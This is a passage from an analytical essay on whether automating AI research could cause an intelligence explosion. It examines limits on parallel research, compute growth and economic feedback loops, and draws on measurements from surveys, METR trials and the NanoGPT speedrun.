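Trammell finds this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that wants to make robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over.

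He therefore adds "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. An accurate simulator of the production line would count, because engineers could test many changes on it at once. So would Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the smaller of two quantities:

useful effort = min(R, P)

R is research effort as before, and P is the most effort that current technology can put to use. Once R passes P, extra researchers add nothing. Better tools can raise P, but developing them is also research and faces the same limits. Trammell works out the theory in a longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

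### Three paths after automation

Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A, and the ceiling P rises in proportion to A^p. As long as the ceiling limits research, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λp − β).

Trammell describes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort (p is 1 or more), the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, but fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress still explodes, only later. If it rises just fast enough to offset that difficulty, growth is steady. The table uses the earlier values, λ = 1 and β = 0.4, and assumes the first doubling of A takes a year. The last row adds a case in which the ceiling never rises.

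| Ceiling rises in proportion to | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 2.9 years | Explosion within 3 years |
| A^0.7 | 81% | 4.7 years | Explosion within 5.4 years |
| A^0.4 | 100% | 10 years | Steady growth |
| Fixed | 132% | 47 years | Growth slows |

Automation could still bring a large benefit if growth is steady. If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and current technology could coordinate the work of at most 20,000, then replacing the humans with millions of AI researchers would make progress 20 times as fast. Progress would then continue at that rate without accelerating further.

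We can't infer from past growth which of these paths to expect. Trammell thinks that research has usually been short of researchers, not of ways to coordinate them. If so, the ceiling had little effect on past progress, and every row of the table is compatible with the same history. Low returns to research in the past would still rule out an explosion, but high returns would no longer be enough to establish one, because λ/β has to exceed 1/p instead of 1. If λ/β is 4, the top of the range that Eth and Davidson gave in their Forethought paper before allowing for compute, p only has to exceed 0.25. If λ/β is 1.2, as Davidson and Houlden later estimated, p has to exceed 0.83, so even a moderate lag in coordination would prevent the acceleration.

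### Steps that have to wait

One reason for a ceiling is that some research steps can't start until earlier ones finish. A training run is a long series of small changes to a model's weights, each made to the result of the previous one. With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments side by side, but Trammell points out that shortening each one takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. Experiments that build on earlier results must also wait their turn. If each round of these takes a week, a laboratory can complete about 52 rounds a year, however many agents it has.

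More agents can make each round more productive by trying more ideas and keeping the best. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when each is unlikely to succeed. If each approach has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, ten give a 65% chance that at least one works, and 50 give more than 99%. Beyond that, extra attempts at the same problem in the same round add almost nothing to the chance of success.

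The gain needed from each round therefore depends heavily on how long a round takes. To pass Davidson's 100,000-fold threshold for an explosion within a year, each round would have to improve efficiency by about 25% if rounds took a week, or about 3% if they took a day.

However, a delay doesn't necessarily make progress slow. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) modifies the research equation so that discoveries improve the AI workforce only after a fixed delay for training and deployment. In this model, A never becomes infinite in finite time, however short the delay. But if r, the measure of returns to research, is above 1, the exponent of A is multiplied by r after every delay. Suppose r is 2, the delay is six months and A has already risen tenfold. Leaving aside constant factors, A will have risen about 100-fold six months later, 10,000-fold after a year and 100-million-fold after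 18 months.

AI systems could also shorten the rounds. Suppose people spend three days of each week thinking and coding, and the experiments then run for four. AI researchers that think 50 times as fast would cut the round to just over four days, allowing about 90 rounds a year. After that, only shorter experiments would help much. A laboratory could shorten them by using smaller runs or, as Eth and Davidson suggest, by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. But small runs can mislead researchers about what will work at the frontier.

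It's also unclear how many discoveries have to come one after another. Trammell suggests looking at the history of the NanoGPT speedrun. If its improvements work separately, contestants could have found them all at the same time, but if they work well only in combination, contestants probably had to find them in sequence. Gundlach and colleagues' tests hint at the second possibility, since the modern Transformer components they removed seemed to work best together.

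### Duplication and coordination

Large groups also waste effort. If a field had 1,000 equally promising ideas and each of 1,000 agents picked one at random, they would test only about 630 of them, because many agents would pick the same idea. If the agents kept a shared list of who was doing what, they could test all 1,000. But even then, another thousand agents would have nothing to test until someone thought of more ideas.

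Copies of one AI system may duplicate work more than people do, because they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to train teams of AI systems to be more varied than human teams, though today's AI teams are much less varied than human ones.

In other ways, AI researchers should be easier to coordinate. New copies can start with everything an existing copy knows, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. The LessWrong post *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* adds that a developer can apply any extra training to every copy. One commenter objects that training a model on one task slightly damages its performance on others, so a laboratory probably couldn't merge a million separately trained copies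 into one model with all their skills. Sharing written notes avoids this problem, but if a million agents each write a page a day, no agent can read more than a tiny part of those pages.

Trammell accepts that switching from people to AI could raise the ceiling a lot, but he thinks this would happen only once, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers could eventually reach the new ceiling. Developers can keep investing in coordination. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that they would stop relying on elaborate prompts and train models specifically for teamwork. Trammell also lists benefits of automation that don't depend on the number of researchers. AI researchers could develop better research taste much faster than people do, and they presumably won't leave to start competing companies.

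### What larger groups of agents achieve

In the largest published comparison, *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research gave groups of agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. The agents had no manager. Each one read a shared record of the group's progress, claimed a piece of work, completed and tested it, and merged it into the common code. On average across five very large programs, one agent's version passed 19.3% of the tests, compared with 20.7% for 8 agents, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. For one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, the researchers tested up to 1,024 agents. The score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128, or about 2.4 percentage points per doubling, and then to 55.1% with 1,024, or about 1.4 points per doubling.

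Some agents in the largest group became specialists in merging other agents' work. This shows that AI systems can organise themselves to some extent, but also that a large workforce uses some of its labour for coordination.

Smaller studies show that the benefit of adding agents depends heavily on how they work together. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working independently achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. Teams kept improving for longer as agents were added. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra one added 1.27% to the teams' score and 0.64% to the score of independent agents. With 100 agents, several medium-sized teams did better than either one big team or 100 separate agents. This fits Trammell's idea that better coordination raises the ceiling.

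But communication isn't always enough to make additional agents useful. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four parallel agents beat one on three of four tasks but did no better on nanochat-autoresearch, the task closest to AI research. Agents that shared their findings still plateaued, and 30 more proposals from each improved the result by only 1.4%. On one task, a team that periodically discarded its working history finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents. Copying context perfectly may therefore spread a fixed way of thinking along with useful knowledge.

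In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam treats such results as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He argues that the returns to extra agents look logarithmic or worse, so each tenfold increase in agents adds at most the same amount. He contrasts this with a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, which assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, implying a λ of about 1.4.

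If Naam is right, the feedback loop is much weaker than in the usual models. With logarithmic returns and ideas that never get harder to find, the growth rate of A would rise in proportion to the logarithm of A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives this as an example of doubly exponential growth, which is very fast but never infinite. If ideas get harder to find, even slowly, that eventually outweighs the logarithm and growth slows.

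The evidence for logarithmic returns is weaker than it looks, because most of these experiments measure scores on a task. A group of agents may pass the easy tests first, and its score can then flatten because the remaining tests are harder, even if the agents aren't getting in each other's way. Naam himself accepts that extra agents are useful for speed, which is what the research equation is about.

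Zhan and colleagues' progress checks give a rough idea of how adding agents affects speed. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while 8 agents first did so at 90 minutes. If 16 times as many agents work about three times as fast, λ is about 0.4. This estimate is crude and comes from one program, and copying an existing program is probably easier to divide up than research. Still, it is far below the 1.4 that Chan and colleagues assume.

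Fitted formulas don't settle what would happen with millions of agents either. *AIRA_2* (2026) models the score of a group of AI research agents as

score = 100 · g/(g + 1), where g = a · log(1 + bt) · log(1 + cN)

Here N is the number of agents, t is the time they have, and a, b and c are constants. With enough agents, the score approaches 100 however short the time. Trammell doubts this, but the researchers required their formula to have this property before they fitted it.

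Results from a single large group are even harder to interpret. Naam mentions OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. He points out that we can't tell from the number of agents what the additional ones contributed. Finding out would require giving the same problem to smaller groups.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined research problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring each group's progress over a fixed period. Experimenters would look for the point at which extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, then test whether better coordination tools move that point, and by how much. They would have to separate these effects from the problem getting harder as the groups make progress, perhaps by comparing how long each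 group takes to reach the same target. Larger groups would also need proportionally more chips, or a shortage of compute would look like poor coordination.

The speedrun suits this test partly because AI agents' results can be compared with people's. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how coding agents carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. They cut the number of training steps in one version of the contest by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. But Prime Intellect didn't compare groups of different sizes, so we can't tell whether half as many agents would have done as well.

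Even a well-designed experiment would measure only the current ceiling. Trammell's three cases depend on how fast that ceiling rises as AI improves, so experimenters would have to repeat the test with several generations of models. They would also have to distinguish better teamwork from better agents. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) separates the two in a theory where the agents' average competence sets the level of output and their ability to coordinate determines how output changes with group size. If a new model doubled the output of every group, large or small, its agents would be more competent but no better at working together in groups of a million.

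## Whether compute grows fast enough to lift the limit

Most of the calculations so far assume a fixed stock of chips, but laboratories buy more every year. A laboratory with a more capable model can earn more from customers and raise more from investors. It can spend that money on chips for training, experiments and AI researchers, and so build an even more capable model. Economists call this an economic feedback loop. It could raise the limits that scarce compute sets on AI research, but only as fast as new chips arrive.

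### Loops that reinforce each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of sectors. Research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

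Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain steady growth alone may be strong enough together. Suppose that software and chip technology are the only sectors (the numbers here are invented). When software is 1% better, its researchers improve it 0.8% faster. Steady percentage growth would require 1%, so software's percentage growth slows if chips stay the same. Chip technology works the same way. But if a 1% improvement in each technology also speeds up progress in the other by 0.3%, making both 1% better speeds up progress in both by 1.1%, and percentage growth accelerates.

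To handle any number of sectors, Davidson and colleagues put these effects into a matrix, M. Each entry is the percentage by which progress in one sector speeds up when another sector (or the same one) is 1% more advanced. Growth accelerates if

largest eigenvalue of M > 1

The largest eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops. In the example it is 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1. If better chips sped up software research but better software did nothing for chips, the eigenvalue would be only 0.8 and growth would slow, because the gains in software would never feed back into chips.

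World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that a dollar spent on running AI has to return more than a dollar of output. Taken literally, that isn't enough for growth to accelerate, because the return also has to keep rising. If a dollar always returned $1.10 a year later, reinvesting the proceeds would give steady growth of 10% a year.

Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI automates all of software research but only 5% of other sectors, simulated growth still becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, which is similar to Tadepalli's condition that the human share of research tasks has to keep shrinking. So modest automation outside software might make a large difference, though over years instead of months.

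### Three channels

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same condition to a model with one stock of algorithms and four inputs that money can buy. These are training compute, experimental compute, inference compute and data. With simpler symbols than theirs, the condition becomes

uc/β + b(t + d) + bc(e + k)/β > 1

where β is idea difficulty, as before, and each of the other letters is an elasticity.

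| Symbol | A 1% rise in this | Raises this by the symbol's value, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| c | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capabilities |
| u | AI capabilities | Pace of algorithmic discovery |
| b | AI capabilities | Economic output, or a laboratory's budget |
| t, d | Training compute, data | AI capabilities |
| e, k | Experimental compute, inference compute | Pace of algorithmic discovery |

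The first term is the loop that works through algorithms alone. In the second, the money from more capable AI buys training compute and data, which raise capabilities directly, without new algorithms. In the third, the money buys compute for experiments and AI researchers, who then find better algorithms.

With β = 0.4, c = t = 1, u = 0.2, e + k = 0.8 and d = 0 (which ignores data), the first term is 0.5, so progress would slow without the economic loop. If each 1% gain in capabilities raises the budget by 0.3% (b = 0.3), the second term is 0.3 and the third is 0.6. The total is then 1.4, and progress accelerates. With the other values unchanged, progress would accelerate for any b above about 0.17.

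But the formula assumes that 1% more spending on chips buys 1% more chips. This is reasonable for a single growing company, which has little effect on prices. When every laboratory wants the same chips, some of the extra money only raises prices. If 1% more spending buys only 0.5% more chips, the two economic terms halve and the total falls to 0.95, just too low for an acceleration.

### What pays for the chips

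The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue grows about 3-fold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. The two rates are similar, but investors still pay for most of the growth in capacity because they expect more revenue later.

OpenAI had yet to show a profit in December 2025. In October 2025, it had 70% of its revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, twice the share in January 2024, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI reports better margins on business sales amid push for AI dominance* (Bergen, 2025). That 70% has to cover research, salaries and the cost of running ChatGPT for its many free users.

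Investors may not keep paying for more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of current frontier training runs at about $500 million, and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Many companies are struggling to adopt AI successfully, so the returns on the hundreds of billions of dollars going into it are uncertain. If those returns don't come, the report predicts that growth in training compute will slow substantially from its recent rate of fivefold a year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls revenue "a singularly important metric of AI capabilities" for much the same reason.

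So far, AI companies have paid for more compute by attracting a growing share of the world's money, but that share can't rise forever. If yearly spending on AI chips and data centres started at $500 billion and doubled each year, it would reach $32 trillion after six years, roughly the annual output of the US economy. Well before then, spending could keep growing that fast only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

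There is little sign of that yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These figures may understate the benefits, since other research suggests that people value chatbots far more than they pay for them. But the value users don't pay for gives laboratories no revenue to spend on chips.

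Besides money, continued growth in compute would need energy, land, water and rare earth materials, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The paper also warns that the environmental impact could make this growth less acceptable to the public. Twice as many chips may also do less than twice as much useful work, because when thousands of chips work together, they can spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

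Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch expects investors to prefer steps of about tenfold, checking the returns from each before paying for the next. At 3.3-fold growth a year, a tenfold step takes about 23 months, and it would take longer as projects get larger, because larger projects take longer to build.

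### If compute slows down

Slower growth in compute could delay AI progress by years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and not on labour. The research equation then settles at

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

If algorithms improved faster than this, ideas would get harder to find faster than extra compute could offset, and progress would slow to this rate again. At recent rates of growth, the adjustment takes months. If λ/β is 1 and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency also grows 3.3-fold a year. If compute growth falls to 1.8-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, efficiency growth falls to 1.8-fold too. On this model, steadily growing compute can support steady progress even as ideas get harder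 to find, but progress can't speed up unless compute growth does.

Whitfill and colleagues used this result to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate. In OpenAI's own spending projection, compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI systems reach a one-month horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued. For 80% success instead of 50%, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than it would on the trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the wait comes after the slowdown.

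The forecast assumes that each 1% increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by a roughly constant percentage, whatever the scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use largely the same algorithms. The relationship was roughly constant over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't draw a firm conclusion from only two families, and they had to estimate most of the horizons from benchmark scores. If the levelling off is real, a slowdown in compute growth would slow progress more than they forecast.

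The projected dates already look too late. Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, counts a month of work as roughly 166 hours, so reaching a one-month horizon would take about 3.4 more doublings. At the more recent pace of 131 days per doubling, that would take about 15 months, and AI systems would get there in 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. Longer tasks and higher reliability could still be delayed by years.

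The assumption about labour matters more than the dates. Whitfill and colleagues say that it rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their forecast can't be used as evidence against one. In an appendix, they add labour to the research equation with σ equal to 1. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight, λ/β is 1, and both have been growing at the same rate. If compute growth then halves while labour keeps growing at its old rate, the time horizon grows at 63% of its old rate instead of 50%. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so slower compute growth would tend to slow the growth of AI labour too.

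### Years for chips, weeks for algorithms

A laboratory can start using a better algorithm on its existing chips within weeks, but a new data centre and its power supply can take years. At 3.3-fold a year, compute grows by about 10% in a month, about 50% in four months and 36-fold in three years. When ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs have equal weight, unlimited AI researchers can speed up research less than sixfold with today's chips. After three years of compute growth, the limit under the same formula is about 200-fold, although ideas would have become harder to find. A shortage of compute might therefore prevent a sudden jump in the first few months but matter much less a few years later.

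Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* roughly estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements, but the order makes sense. Producing more chips depends less on finding new ideas, since a chipmaker can double its output by building a second copy of a factory. But this loop is also the slowest, because factories take much longer to build than software takes to improve.

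Growing compute therefore makes an eventual acceleration more likely but adds little to the chance of a sudden one. A laboratory could still suddenly increase its research compute by taking chips away from its customers, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for future chips. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that demand for its models was growing faster than capacity, so it has few spare chips for researchers.

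### Experiments or AI researchers

Before new chips arrive, a laboratory also has to divide its research compute between experiments and AI researchers. Let E be the compute for experiments and I the inference compute for AI researchers. If algorithms make AI researchers A times as efficient but leave experiments unchanged, the CES formula gives the best division as

I/E = constant × A^(σ − 1)

Suppose that the laboratory starts with an even split and its AI researchers then become 100 times as efficient.

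| σ | Best share for AI researchers | Best share for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 1% |

If AI researchers and experiments are complements, the laboratory soon has all the thinking it can use and should move chips to experiments, which also raises the limit on progress. When σ is 0.5, unlimited efficiency would only double the pace of research if chips stayed evenly split between AI researchers and experiments, but would quadruple it if the laboratory could move nearly all of them to experiments.

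OpenAI has recently moved in the other direction, increasing the share of its research compute used for coding inference 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. Coding agents had only just become good enough to do much of the work, and a laboratory would give them more chips at that point whatever the value of σ, so the increase is only weak evidence that σ is above 1. If the share fell again as agents became more efficient, that would be better evidence that the two are complements.

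Spending on agents has kept rising since July. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the October figure at $2,400, and at $23,000 for researchers at the 90th percentile. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. Running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges for them. But if customers are waiting for capacity, the full cost is closer to the revenue OpenAI gives up by using that capacity itself.

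OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If σ equals 1, these answers imply that compute counts about 1.4 times as much as staff in research. OpenAI's spending in 2024 implied a ratio of about 2.6, so the researchers seem to think labour matters more than that spending suggests. But they were guessing about a hypothetical trade, and they were valuing all their agents at once, so their answers don't show whether OpenAI should use its next chip to run another agent or another experiment.

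So far, the agents don't seem to have crowded out experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI says the increase coincided with both wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and more available compute, so how much each contributed is hard to say. If its stock of chips had been fixed, OpenAI would have had to take compute for the extra agents from experiments, training runs or customers.

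## How strong the feedback from AI to AI research is now

OpenAI's spending on agents is a sign of how useful it finds them, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up progress. Some economists think this speedup is the main thing to find out. They argue that whether bottlenecks stop an acceleration or AI systems get around them depends on a few quantities that laboratories could measure. Cunningham and colleagues developed a test based on this view and applied it to public data in September 2026. They found the feedback too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

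### A test made of three elasticities

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more research effort brings 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. When one effect leads to another, their elasticities multiply.

The test follows the feedback loop from algorithms to AI capability, then to research effort and back to algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

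return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is λ/β from the research equation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from past growth rates, as Tadepalli does. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

The last term needs a scale for capability. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Across the models they compare, each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more ECI points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, although Gundlach and colleagues' results on scale cast doubt on this. In the test's units, the response is 6.5.

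That leaves the middle term, x, which is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point. The condition becomes 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x has to exceed about 15%. Gaining one ECI point from algorithms alone takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Further improvements are then harder to find, so keeping up the same percentage growth takes 15% more research effort. If the extra point raises research effort by more than that, growth speeds up.

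Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this test, Anthropic would have had a self-sustaining acceleration if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

Nobody has measured that, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the response from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6.

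### How easily the answer changes

Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the economists, call this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The first row below uses their figures, and the other rows apply the same formula to different inputs.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What becomes four times as productive | Threshold per ECI point | Estimated response per point | Strength of the loop |
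|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | All research | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | All research | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | Labour, a third of research | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| 10-fold | Labour, a third of research | 7% | 3% | 0.39 |

The tenfold gain is Anson Ho's best guess for all software progress in AI. Using it doubles the return to research, which is enough for the loop to pass the test. The one-third share comes from an Epoch AI estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing leading models. With that share and σ equal to 1, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that, for this reason, gains on people's own tasks overstate the gain to research.

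The tenfold figure fits poorly with the other numbers. With a response of 6.5, tenfold gains would add about 15 ECI points a year even if training compute never grew. METR was already testing Opus 4.8 in July 2026, so Anthropic's 16 points took at most 17 months. Tenfold gains would have added 21 points in that time. If better algorithms accounted for all 16 points and research effort tripled each year, the threshold would be about 10%, just above the estimated response. Growth in training compute probably accounted for some of the points, which would raise the threshold. So the loop probably fell short of the threshold on average over those months, unless research effort grew more slowly than the economists assume.

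They also suggest estimating the response from spending. A 2023 study of how far extra inference can replace extra training implies that one ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The response is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. That share would have to be at least half for the response to reach the 15% threshold, and no laboratory has published its share.

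An average can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to grow as models improve, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation also leaves out the revenue that pays for more chips, and including it would strengthen the estimated feedback. Whitfill and Cunningham say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Tadepalli's simulation was also inconclusive, with both conditions for an explosion holding in 49% of the draws.

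### What trials and surveys can measure

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on software they knew well. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI was saving them time, and they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. The tools in that trial are now long out of date, but the developers' error is still a good reason to doubt later surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

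METR's next trial was harder to interpret. Dubach reports that it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new ones, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included a slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial may have missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR (2026) plans shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules.

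METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how AI changed the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median gains were between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

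In one example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the time saved is a poor measure of what the fixes were worth.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. If the gain is twofold instead of fourfold, the response in Cunningham and colleagues' test falls from 9% to about 4% per ECI point.

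### Apples within reach

These surveys are about people working with AI. Another way to judge the feedback is by how much AI systems can improve algorithms alone. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model gives a reason agents might do well at first and then stall.

Suppose that an agent can reach only 20 of the apples in an orchard, and that each $1,000 lets it pick half of those still within reach. A person picks only three apples per $1,000 but can reach all of them. (The numbers here are invented.)

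| Money spent | Apples the agent picks | Apples the person picks |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| $2,000 | 15 | 6 |
| $4,000 | 18.8 | 12 |
| $6,000 | 19.7 | 18 |
| $8,000 | 19.9 | 24 |

The agent picks far more apples per dollar than the person on a small budget, but running it again doesn't double the number picked, because the apples it can reach are nearly gone. The person overtakes it at a budget of about $6,600, which METR calls the agent's expenditure horizon. A sensible owner would switch to the person much earlier, after spending about $2,000 on the agent, because the next $1,000 would get three apples from the person and fewer from the agent. By then the agent has picked 15 apples, which would have cost $5,000 to pick by hand, so it has saved $3,000.

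METR (2026) measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026, bringing the training time down to 1.43 minutes. METR estimates that each further 1% of speed costs $2,500 in human labour. This estimate is based partly on interviews with two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed.

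METR then set agents to work on a record from March 2026 in six long runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' changes were usable, but described most of them as adjustments to settings. The contest's third record, by contrast, introduced the Muon optimizer.

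Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to a lot of hardware and they used it wastefully. Cheaper experiments would have barely changed the horizons, since the agents' progress had levelled off. More chips would probably not have helped these agents much either, because they had run out of good ideas.

Anthropic's own test of this skill looks far more impressive. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the starting code four times as fast. The apple-picking model is consistent with both results, because the starting code left a lot of room for improvement and agents should beat people when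 the comparison is with only a few hours of human work.

The strength of the feedback loop depends mostly on how much further each new model can take AI research. If each generation quickly makes a few more advances and then stalls, agents will bring a series of limited gains. But the limit could also move quickly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. He thinks a persistent and capable system could make many similar gains in AI research.

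METR's study can't settle how strong the feedback is now, because it didn't include models released around the time it was published, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested only agents working alone. In most laboratory work today, people use agents for the easy gains and then take over, which should produce better results than people or agents working separately.

### More code and the same trend

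By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

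Progress on public measures didn't multiply in the same way. In September 2026, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a current loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as in the table's third row. According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam saw no sign yet that AI progress had sped up and argued that OpenAI's agents could automate only short pieces of research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

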